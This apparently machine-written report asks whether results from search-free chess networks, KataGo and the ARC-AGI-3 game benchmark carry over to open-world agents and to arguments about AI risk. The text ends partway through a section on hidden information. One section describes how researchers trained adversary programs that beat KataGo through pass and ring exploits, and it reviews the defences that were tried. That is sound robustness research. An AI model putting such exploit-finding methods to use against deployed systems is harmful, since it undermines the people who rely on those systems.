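# Whether results from game-playing AI carry over to open-world agents and their risks

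## How a network plays without search, and what could carry over

Chess has been a standard test of artificial intelligence for most of the field's history. Until recently, every program that beat strong players used search. It tried out its own moves, the opponent's replies and the answers to those replies, often through hundreds of thousands of positions, and then played the move that led to the best outcome. Neural networks can now play chess very well without search, taking a position as input and producing a move as output.

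In this report, optimists doubt that AI development will produce dangerous autonomous agents, and pessimists expect that it will. Both can cite the chess network as evidence about agents that act outside games, such as programs that carry out long jobs on a computer or robots that work in ordinary buildings. Optimists can point out that the network plays superbly and does nothing else. The pessimists' evidence is that training produced this skill without any programmer spelling out how to play. Whether either argument is sound depends on what a game provides its player and on what exactly is supposed to carry over.

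### Policies, values and search

A *policy network* is a neural network that maps the current situation to a choice of action. In chess, it takes in a position and gives each possible move a probability. A *value* is an estimate of how things will turn out, such as the chance of winning from a given position. *Search* means examining possible sequences of future actions and their outcomes when choosing an action. Yoav Goldberg (2024), a critic of the result at the centre of this section, estimates that the leading chess engine, Stockfish, searches roughly 5 million positions per second on an ordinary four-core processor, or about 250,000 in a twentieth of a second.

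Some engines, such as DeepMind's AlphaZero and its open-source recreation, Leela Chess Zero, use a network to guide a search. The network's policy output suggests which moves to explore first, and its value output rates the positions that the search reaches. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes how Leela trains on games it plays against itself, with the policy output learning to match how often the search visited each move and the value output learning to predict who won.

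*Search-free play* is play in which no search program runs when the player picks a move. The network may still look ahead internally, meaning that it represents future moves in a way that affects its present choice. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found signs of such look-ahead in Leela's network.

### A game as a decision process

Researchers describe a game, like most tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly, as a decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, and the agent receives an observation *O*(*s*) of all or part of it. The agent picks an action *a* from *A*(*s*), the set of actions available in that state. A transition rule *T* then gives the next state, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*), or probabilities over next states where chance plays a part. A reward function *R* gives a number, the reward, which training pushes the agent to increase. In chess the reward can be 1 for a win,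 ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and it arrives only when the game ends.

The state-value *V*(*s*) is the reward that the player to move can expect from state *s*. The action-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the reward that player can expect after playing *a* in *s*. In chess, the two players' rewards add up to 1 and the turn passes with every move, so *Q*(*s*, *a*) = 1 − *V*(*s′*), where *s′* is the state after the move and *V*(*s′*) is the opponent's expected reward.

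Each of the four properties that make games convenient for machines belongs to one part of this definition.

Under *closed rules*, the rulebook fixes every position that can arise (the states) and every move a player can make in it (the actions).

*A full view of the state*, or full observability, means that the agent's input contains everything that affects what happens next. In chess, that is slightly more than the pieces on the board. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists the side to move, the right to castle, whether the special pawn capture called en passant is available, and the move count and repetition record that decide certain draws.

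*A fixed objective* concerns the reward. Checkmate wins, and nobody revises that halfway through a game or argues afterwards about whether it happened.

*Cheap simulation* means that a computer can apply the transition rule to work out the position after any move exactly, as often as needed, with very little computation. This differs from closed rules, since a process can follow exactly known laws and still take a great deal of computation to simulate, as airflow over a wing does.

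An open-world task is one where nobody has listed the relevant facts, possible actions and success conditions in advance. For a task like running a small business, one can still write down the symbols *s*, *a*, *T*, *O* and *R*, but no one can specify what they stand for.

### DeepMind's chess transformer, step by step

The best-known case of search-free play comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a search-based chess engine's judgement a network could learn. They downloaded 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and extracted about 530 million positions. For every legal move in every position, they gave Stockfish 16, then the strongest engine, 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples,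 which was feasible only because an engine can apply the rules of chess with very little computation.

Stockfish reports its estimates in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and the researchers converted a score *c* into a win percentage with a formula that Lichess publishes:

win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208·*c*))

An advantage of one pawn means about a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns about 75%. The range from 0 to 100% was divided into 128 equal bins, and the network was trained to predict the right bin.

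The network is a transformer, the design that also underlies large language models, with 270 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes a position, written as 77 symbols, and one candidate move, and outputs a probability for each of the 128 bins. It was trained to put high probability on or near the bin containing Stockfish's estimate, with between two and three passes through the whole dataset.

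To play, a small program lists the legal moves, runs the network once for each, averages the predicted win percentages for each move, and plays the move with the highest average. As an example with invented values, suppose there are three legal moves and four bins instead of 128.

| Move | 0–25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | 75–100% | Average win chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 60.0% |
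| B | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 62.5% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 57.5% |

Each average is the sum of the bin midpoints (12.5%, 37.5% and so on), each multiplied by its probability. The program chooses by the average alone, so it plays B. Move C has the largest share of probability in the top bin, but its large share in the bottom bin lowers its average.

This procedure never computes the position a move would produce. The network receives the current position and a move, and its estimate has to account for whatever would follow. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a state-value version, in which the program applies the rules of chess to produce the position after each legal move, and the network rates that position from the opponent's side. If the ratings after A, B and C were 41%, 37% and 44%, the program would again play B, the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This version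 uses the transition rule for exactly one step. A third version, a policy network, output a move directly. In tests with a small 9-million-parameter model, the action-value version solved 83% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value version 78% and the direct policy 66%. Much of that difference came from the amount of data, since one position yields many action-values but only one best move.

The network could hardly have just memorized its 15 billion examples. Chess games reach new positions within a few moves, and only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzle positions in the main test occurred in the training data. The large network still solved 95.4% of those puzzles, where a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right.

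Goldberg complains instead that many readers wrongly took the result to show that a network had learned chess by watching people play. The network was trained to reproduce the judgements of an expert that had searched ahead from each position, not to predict the players' moves or who won. The surrounding program also handled much of the chess by keeping track of turns and castling rights and offering the network only legal moves.

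The program still used search for some moves. When several moves all lead to a near-certain win, they fall into the same top bin, and the network may switch between winning plans without ever delivering mate. (It also keeps no record of earlier positions, which causes trouble with draws by repetition.) To prevent the switching, Ruoss and colleagues added a patch that played Stockfish's choice whenever the top five moves all scored above 99%. Goldberg objects that this brings search back in, and by the definition used here he is right about those moves. But they occur in positions that are already won, so the patch cannot explain how the network got a winning position.

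### How strong is it?

Chess players measure strength on the Elo scale, where only the differences between ratings matter. A player rated 400 points above another should score about 91%. The DeepMind network earned a Lichess rating of 2895 against humans in blitz, a fast form of chess with a few minutes per player, and 2299 against other programs on the same site. Ruoss and colleagues also ran their own tournament and anchored its ratings to the 2299 figure.

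| Player in the tournament | Search at play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network alone | no | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value network alone | no | 1992 |
| Leela Chess Zero, policy network alone | no | 2292 |
| DeepMind transformer, 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network alone | no | 2418 |
| AlphaZero with search | yes | 2470 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per move (the teacher) | yes | 2711 |
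| Leela Chess Zero with search | yes | 2858 |

The student came within about 400 points of its teacher. Leela's policy network was as strong as the DeepMind network, though it wasn't built to play alone. Adding search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, enough for an expected score of about 96% against the version without search. Ruoss and colleagues warn against close comparisons between families of systems, because the entrants differed in training and in how much of the game's history they received. Comparing a single system with and without search avoids that problem. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports an even wider gap for one network, which reached 1,658 by policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns were diminishing by then, as the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points.

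Ruoss and colleagues described a Lichess rating of 2895 as grandmaster level, a description that was disputed. The grandmaster title requires a rating of 2500 from FIDE, the international chess federation, which rates games played in person. A LessWrong post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, raised two main doubts. First, Lichess ratings are higher than FIDE ratings, and the post's author guessed that the difference is perhaps 200 to 300 points. Second, the 2895 rating was based on about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot, and they may be unlike players in general.

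The paper gives three possible reasons why the network's rating was almost 600 points lower against programs than against humans. Humans resign hopeless positions, whereas programs play on and sometimes escape defeat because the network fails to finish off a won game. The two groups of players seldom meet, so their ratings may not share a scale. And the network makes occasional tactical mistakes that programs exploit more effectively. In the comments under the post, the network's makers replied that it had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and lost only 2 of 365 games against humans of all levels. The post's author accepted this and said so at the top of the post. Those results were unpublished, however, and six blitz games are a small sample. Another commenter pointed out that blitz also favours this kind of player, because a human plays better with an hour to think than with three minutes,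 while a network that runs once per legal move gains nothing from the extra time.

The disagreement over calling these networks "grandmaster-level" has lasted into 2026. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, use the label for a later Leela network. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, work with the same network and avoid the label. They point out that nobody has tested any of these networks at classical time controls, the slow games needed to settle the claim, and that the only reported games against a human away from Lichess are five against a player rated about 2100. Their phrase "master strength" is the safer description. The choice of label matters little for what carries over, because either way a network playing without search is better at fast chess than all but a small fraction of humans,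 and much weaker than the same kind of network with search.

Search-free networks have also improved since. Within weeks, the Leela team replied to DeepMind in *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024), with puzzle results that put its newest networks ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) then reported that a Leela transformer was rated 2347 when it played its top policy move and 2385 when it compared values after each legal move, against 2299 for DeepMind's network. By 2026 Monroe and colleagues had reached 2374 and 2466, respectively. Their policy player needs about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per turn, compared with about 427 billion for DeepMind's network. Most of that reduction comes from running the network once per turn instead of once for each legal move, and some comes from a design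 that builds in the geometry of the board.

Several of these comparisons use puzzle scores, which may not reliably measure playing strength. As a control, Miłosz and colleagues trained the 2374-rated network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, the best in their study, but its playing strength fell by about 258 points.

### Network, method, inference

"Chess results carry over" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

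The first question is whether the trained network still works in a new setting with the same parameters and no further training. Within chess, this can be tested by experiment. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) evaluates a search-free transformer, trained on Stockfish's choices, on positions unlike those it learned from. Beyond chess, the input format is a barrier. The DeepMind network accepts 77 symbols and one of 1,968 possible moves, and it returns a win percentage. It can't take an email or a floor plan as input, so nobody can turn it into an open-world agent by installing it somewhere else. A language model, by contrast, can take any text as input. Ruoss and colleagues included one in their comparison, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had trained on general text. It rated 1755 against bots and solved 66.5% of the puzzles, so it played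 reasonably well, though far below the specialists. In that case a general network carried over to a game, but the arguments about risk require transfer from games to the open world.

The training method is a second thing that might transfer. Miłosz and colleagues provide an example in which it already has, from language models to chess. Leela's network had learned to imitate a search, and they wanted it to become better at playing without one. They let it play against itself with no search and scored every move by how far it changed the network's own estimate of the game:

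*A*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − *v*(*s′*)) − *v*(*s*)

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the value for whichever side is to move. If a position is worth an estimated 0.55 before a move, and the next position is worth 0.40 to the opponent and so 0.60 to the player who moved, the move gained 0.05, and training makes it more likely in future. On its own, this process leads the network to settle on a few moves and stop trying others. Training therefore also included a penalty for dropping any move that the original network had rated as promising, a method researchers had recently used on language models. A similar penalty is standard when developers train language models on human ratings or on verifiable rewards, which an automatic check such as a test suite computes.

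The method can therefore be used elsewhere, but only where its requirements are met. Comparing two sets of move probabilities takes little computation when there are a few dozen legal moves. It takes much more when a language model chooses each word from its whole vocabulary, which is one reason the version common in language models differs. The chess run also played 1,024 games at once for 2,000 updates, or about two million moves in all. The program could carry out each move immediately, and every game ended in an undisputed result. All this training produced a gain of about 17 points. Tasks where attempts are slow, or where success is a matter of opinion, may provide very little usable feedback for the same equations.

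The third sense is an inference from the chess result to other systems, which doesn't require reusing the network or its training recipe. Goldberg's example is the step from "a transformer learned chess from watching games" to "a language model can learn the meaning of language from reading text". He objects that the first half is false, because the chess network learned from 15 billion expert judgements, and nothing comparable accompanies ordinary text. This objection would hold even if chess and language were alike in every relevant way. He concludes that we can learn more from the result about chess than about the learning abilities of machines. Ruoss and colleagues interpret the result more broadly. They count it among a growing number of cases in which a transformer learns a sophisticated algorithm, and argue that such networks are a general means of approximating algorithms. The network's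 generalization to unseen positions partly supports this view, though the algorithm it learned to approximate had supplied an answer for every training example.

On risk, the same researchers reason as the optimists do. They write that closed domains such as chess have little effect on the world, and that a network that learns from a stronger teacher is unlikely to surpass it by much. They conclude that the method has little potential to introduce unknown capabilities quickly. The point about the teacher depends on the training method, as they recognize when they contrast it with self-play. AlphaZero's training starts from a network with random parameters and has no outside teacher to limit it. Its successor Leela, trained in the same way, used search in their tournament and finished 147 points above the version of Stockfish that had taught the DeepMind network.

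## Closed rules and unfamiliar games

Self-play requires the rules of the game, though not a teacher. Leela can train against itself because a program lists the legal moves in every position, carries out the chosen one and recognizes when the game is over. The rules also determine a chess network's inputs and outputs. DeepMind's transformer has a fixed list that covers every possible chess move, and its input format can describe any arrangement of the pieces. Since future games will follow the same rules as the training games, whatever the network has learned about how bishops move or which endgames are winning will stay true.

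An agent can lose these advantages in different ways. It may meet unusual positions under the same rules. The rules may change, or the agent may never have learned them. In other cases, nobody may be able to write down a complete set of rules. A system can cope well with one of these situations and badly with another, so each needs its own evidence.

### Unusual positions under the same rules

Even when a game has closed rules, training covers only a small part of the positions the rules allow. The board game Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, and a program that learns by self-play is trained only on those that arise in games between copies of itself.

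In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for positions that such training misses. They targeted KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learns by self-play and, like Leela, uses a network to guide a search. The number of *visits* per move is roughly the number of positions the search examines. Without search, the network plays about as well as one of the hundred best players in Europe. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human when it uses 4,096 visits.

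The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. In ordinary self-play, the search assumes that the opponent picks moves the way the player does. The adversary's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers had to be able to feed positions into that network, but they did not need to inspect its parameters. The adversary began with random parameters and played early, weak versions of KataGo first, then moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

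A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack exploited this rule. The adversary steered the game into positions where KataGo's network passed although it was behind on points, and then passed too. It beat the network without search in 99.9% of games, after training that took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's own. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They trained a new adversary against this version, and it got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. The new adversary won all 1,048 games against the network without search.

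Search made KataGo harder to beat, but the ring attack still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million visits, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The search follows the rules of Go exactly, but it relies on the network to suggest moves and rate positions, and the network misjudges the ring. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from its games and, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time.

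KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions where a ring attack was under way. Later versions almost never lost to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each. One attacker found a trick unrelated to rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

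As another defence, Tseng and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The last defender could beat all the earlier attackers. They also tried a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer suspected that this local processing made large rings hard to judge. The researchers therefore trained a transformer to play Go at professional level, but it was also vulnerable to the ring attack. They now suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because an opponent that works in the same way may never try the attack.

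| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | early pass | no search | 99.9% |
| KataGo, 2022, with passing restricted | ring | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | ring | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after training on ring positions | gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after training on ring positions | new ring | 4,096 | 65% |
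| KataGo, May 2024, after more such training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | final attacker of the race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer Go program | adapted ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the arms race hardly ever won once the defender searched more deeply, and defending against any one known attack took little computation. But the defences did not generalize. A network that had learned to handle one kind of ring could still lose to the next kind, even though the rings look much alike to a human and are about equally easy to handle.

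Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be harder to achieve in open-ended applications, because Go should favour the defender: the attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and the program has more skill than it needs. Their inference is plausible, but Go also favours the attacker. Anyone with a copy of KataGo can play as many practice games against it as their computers allow, and each game ends with an undisputed result. An attacker who has to practise on a live system may get far fewer attempts. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs could be unusually vulnerable.

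The attacks give a firmer reason not to judge a system by its record alone. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. Years of excellent play had not shown how KataGo would handle positions that ordinary games never reach, even though the rules were the same.

### Games whose rules the player must discover

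A specialist chess network cannot take in a new rule. If a tournament allowed pawns to step sideways, the surrounding program could add those moves to its list, but the network would still rate positions as if pawns couldn't make them, because its input describes only the position.

Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues argue that AI is generally bad at unfamiliar games. According to NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, an undated summary of their paper, systems trained on one game can fail when someone changes its rules or even its colours. Language models are trained on text about many games, but they do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar ones. When they succeed, it is often because engineers have built software for that game to interpret the screen, manage memory and carry out moves.

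The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests this ability directly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions meant to measure progress towards human-level AI, released it in March 2026 and described its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of 135 small video games. Anyone can play 25 of them, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private, using 55 to test commercial models and 55 for its competition. Each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Each game uses some or all of five keys, an undo button and clicks on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to work out by playing what the actions do and what counts as winning.

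The foundation's designers excluded words, numbers and familiar symbols so that players could rely only on basic ideas, for example that objects persist, bounce or pursue goals. They also required each game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. They judged two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. A player pressing buttons at random had to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a level, although introductory levels could be easier.

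Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed. On that basis, it says humans can solve 100% of the games, which doesn't mean that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the person in the middle (of the middle two, the one who needed more actions, if the number is even) as the baseline *h*. If the model takes *a* actions, its score for the level is

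*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

An uncompleted level scores 0. Later levels count for more, so the score for a game with *n* levels is

*E* = (1·*S*₁ + 2·*S*₂ + … + *n*·*S*ₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + *n*)

*E* cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so high efficiency on easy levels does not make up for failing the hard ones. The benchmark score is the average of *E* over all games.

A model might complete the first three levels of a five-level game in 10, 40 and 60 actions, against human baselines of 10, 20 and 30, and then get stuck. Its level scores would be 1, 0.25 and 0.25, and its score for the game would be (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15, or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has taken five times the human baseline number of actions. A level completed at that limit earns only 4%.

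Low scores can therefore hide some real progress, but the scores at release were too low to hide much. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 0.40%. (These figures come from the foundation's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, written at the launch, gives 0.37% as the best result, under an earlier rule that used the second-best human as the baseline.) In a five-level game, completing only the introductory level at the human pace earns 6.7%. A model could score 0.50% by doing that in about one game in thirteen and scoring zero in the rest.

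The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did no better, at 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 of their recorded attempts and reasoning traces. It labels one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model correctly identified the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked.

### What the harness changes

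To play a game, a model needs a *harness*, the software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. For its official results, the foundation deliberately used a plain harness, with no tools and the same short prompt for every model. The foundation reasoned that a truly general system shouldn't need people to prepare it for each new task.

An experiment with a harness from Duke University shows how much this choice matters. The harness let a model run Python code to search and reorganize the record of its own moves. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The Decoder describes the first as a known environment and the second as an unfamiliar one, and the foundation uses the pair to argue that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones. But the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* lists the three games for which researchers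 built such harnesses, and neither of these is among them. The pair is better evidence that a single harness can greatly raise the score in one new game and do nothing in another. The 97.1% result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grid and enter its moves correctly, so its earlier score of zero wasn't caused by a failure to do either.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traces much of the difficulty to a more general problem with memory. After every action, the official harness discarded the private reasoning that the model writes before giving an answer. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted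 the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the private reasoning and, when the history grew too long, summarized it instead of deleting text, a method it calls compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores for its own models, but any of its customers can use these settings, and they contain no advice about playing games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation answered that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

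When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. The *Standard* harness carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The *Provider Adapter* harness preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on private games of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

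| Model | What the harness preserves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | the model's replies | private | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | recent moves and brief notes | private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | recent moves and brief notes | public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | private reasoning and a summary of older history | public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | notes chosen by the model | private | 62.7% |
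| GPT-6 Astra | private reasoning and a summary of older history | private | 99.9% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, since the two models had different kinds of memory. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. But the headline goes too far, because Sol reached only 38.3% with much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's own experiment, on public games that the foundation made easier than the private ones. Both the model and the harness contributed. Memory apparently mattered more to Astra than extra reasoning, since with its reasoning effort set to "none" it scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, well above its best result in the Standard harness.

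The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models under equal conditions, but 99.9% is more relevant for judging what a working agent can do, because companies deploy their agents in harnesses that preserve memory. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) also reports that, in one run with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels it completed.

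ARC Prize also observed that Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic *world model*, a representation that predicts how the environment will change after an action. Astra wrote down the game's mechanics, which the designers had withheld, as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. Chess programmers write the rules into the software around a network before the first game, whereas Astra wrote its own version during play, with no change to its parameters. The observation is based on what the model wrote, which is good evidence that it had worked out the rules but weaker evidence that those written rules determined each move.

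It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says it believes that developers' models had trained, by accident or design, on many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. One of Google's models used the benchmark's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not include it. Astra came out more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, long enough for a developer to have produced similar games. The foundation tried to guard against this by giving the private games different mechanics from the public ones. Astra's score therefore shows that it can learn new games of this general type, but not how it would do with a type that nobody had published.

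### What remains of the claim about new video games

The broadest form of Togelius and colleagues' claim, that AI cannot play a game it has never seen, no longer holds. Astra learned dozens of private games and used fewer actions than most people. Their point about scaffolding is also much weaker now, because the Standard harness, which gives no game-specific help, was enough to reach 62.7%, and the Provider Adapter added only memory. NYU reports that they also think language models cannot build up knowledge over a long interaction and would probably need entirely new architectures to do so. For games of this length, however, keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing its history were enough.

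Other parts of the claim still stand. The KataGo attacks support the part about specialists, and nothing in Astra's results suggests that a network trained only on chess or Go would learn a new game. Astra is a general model that people applied to games, like GPT-3.5 when it played chess, so its success is no evidence of transfer from games to other tasks.

Togelius and colleagues also propose a harder test, in which an AI must learn a new game in about the time a skilled human needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure or massive simulation. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this because its games are too short. The median human attempt lasted 7.4 minutes, and the foundation designed the games to take no more than about 20. Full-length commercial games come closer, but there is little evidence from them. OpenAI points to a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a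 randomized challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training data ended. But this was a single challenge, and the training data probably included a good deal about the original game.

The researchers also conclude more broadly that an AI unable to handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the unpredictability of the real world. Optimists who rely on this argument now need different evidence that AI cannot handle new games, at least short ones. Pessimists, however, cannot conclude that an AI able to learn new games would cope with the real world. Acting well there might require that ability along with much else that the AI lacks.

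### When nobody has written the rules

Every ARC-AGI-3 game is a computer program that someone designed, so a complete set of rules exists even if the player does not know them. The rules are also simple enough for some people to work out within minutes. This is why a compact symbolic model can work so well. Once Astra had identified the mechanics correctly, its description covered everything relevant to the game.

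The designers removed other difficulties too. A player can discover every possible action within a few turns by trying each key, unless the software leaves some way to act outside the game. The grid doesn't change while the player thinks, and mistakes do little harm, since some games have an undo button. The prompt states that the model is playing a game and should win, and reaching the next level confirms that it understood the goal of the last one. Most importantly, people have already completed every game, so a player who is stuck can safely assume that a solution exists and that its own theory of the game is wrong.

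Someone running a small business has none of these assurances. No list covers everything the owner could do, from changing a price to suing a supplier or closing a branch. Customers and competitors act while the owner is still deciding. If sales fall, the cause may be something the owner never thought to measure, and there may be no remedy. An AI agent running the business could still write down rules such as "customers buy less when prices rise", but these would be rough generalizations with exceptions it had not yet met. Some work is closer to games, and Togelius and colleagues count programming as an example, but its clear rules and quick feedback are unusual.

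Buntz reports that the foundation called Astra's result a step change in capability but added that a near-perfect score does not prove human-level general intelligence, because the environments are bounded and deterministic. For contrast, he describes a preprint in which AI agents worked as independent researchers for six days with budgets of $3,000. They reviewed the literature competently, wrote code, ran experiments and produced papers. But they also kept pursuing weak hypotheses and had trouble using reviewers' criticism, and their papers received scores of "reject" and "strong reject". The preprint predates Astra's release, so it doesn't show how Astra would have done. The agents could carry out the steps of research but struggled to decide which hypotheses were worth pursuing, a choice that no fixed set of rules determines.

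## Full view of the state and hidden information

A player can know all the rules of a game without knowing its full current state. Poker players know which hands beat which, but they can't see each other's cards. Chess players can see the whole board, which is a large part of why a network with no memory can play chess so well.

If two chess games reach the same state by different routes, including the same record of repeated positions, then the same continuations lead to the same results in both, and the best move is the same. This is called the Markov property, which means that what can happen next depends only on the present state. A policy network can therefore treat each position as a separate problem. Ruoss and colleagues trained DeepMind's network this way, on single positions in shuffled order instead of whole games.

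### Where one board is not enough

This argument requires the input to contain the whole state, but the 77 symbols that DeepMind's network receives omit part of it. A chess game can end in a draw when the same position occurs three times, and the input has no record of earlier positions. The same 77 symbols can therefore describe two situations, one where a strong move wins and another where that move repeats the position and allows a draw. More training couldn't fix this, because the network always produces the same output for the same input.

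The researchers' workaround is a check in the surrounding program. If a move would trigger the repetition rule, the program replaces the network's estimate with 50%, the value of a draw. The program would then choose a move rated at 80% over a repeating move that the network rates at 90%. But the check looks only one move ahead, and the network still can't avoid positions where an opponent could force the repetition. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero avoid the problem because their input includes earlier positions.

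The network drifts between winning plans for a different reason. In one game, the smallest version of the network could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but it played a different knight check that forced mate in five. The training data labelled every forced mate as a 100% win, regardless of length, so the two moves looked equally good. A human who chose the slower mate would remember the plan and carry it out, but the network evaluates each new position afresh. Each extra move adds a small chance of a mistake, so the network sometimes draws or even loses a winning position.

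Ruoss and colleagues write that solving these two problems requires some access to the game's history. They are right about repetition, but the drifting looks more like a fault in the labels. The board alone determines which mate is quickest, so a network trained to rate quicker mates higher could finish the game without the history. Their patch for drifting, which plays Stockfish's choice, doesn't use the history either.

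### Beliefs about what is hidden

A task is *partially observable* when different states can produce the same observation and the difference matters for what happens next. The usual remedy is a *belief state*, *b*, which gives each possible state *s* a probability *b*(*s*). After the agent takes action *a* and receives observation *o*, it updates the belief:

*b′*(*s′*) = Pr(*o* | *s′*, *a*) · Σₛ Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*) · *b*(*s*) / Pr(*o* | *b*, *a*)

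The sum over every state the world might have been in gives the probability that it is now in *s′*. The factor in front is the probability of the observation if *s′* is the true state. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new beliefs add up to 1. If the agent knows all these probabilities, *b* contains everything useful in its history, so a policy that takes *b* as input needs no other memory.

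The board game Stratego is a simple example of hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's Flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it attacks or is attacked. Bombs cannot move, but they destroy almost any piece that attacks them.

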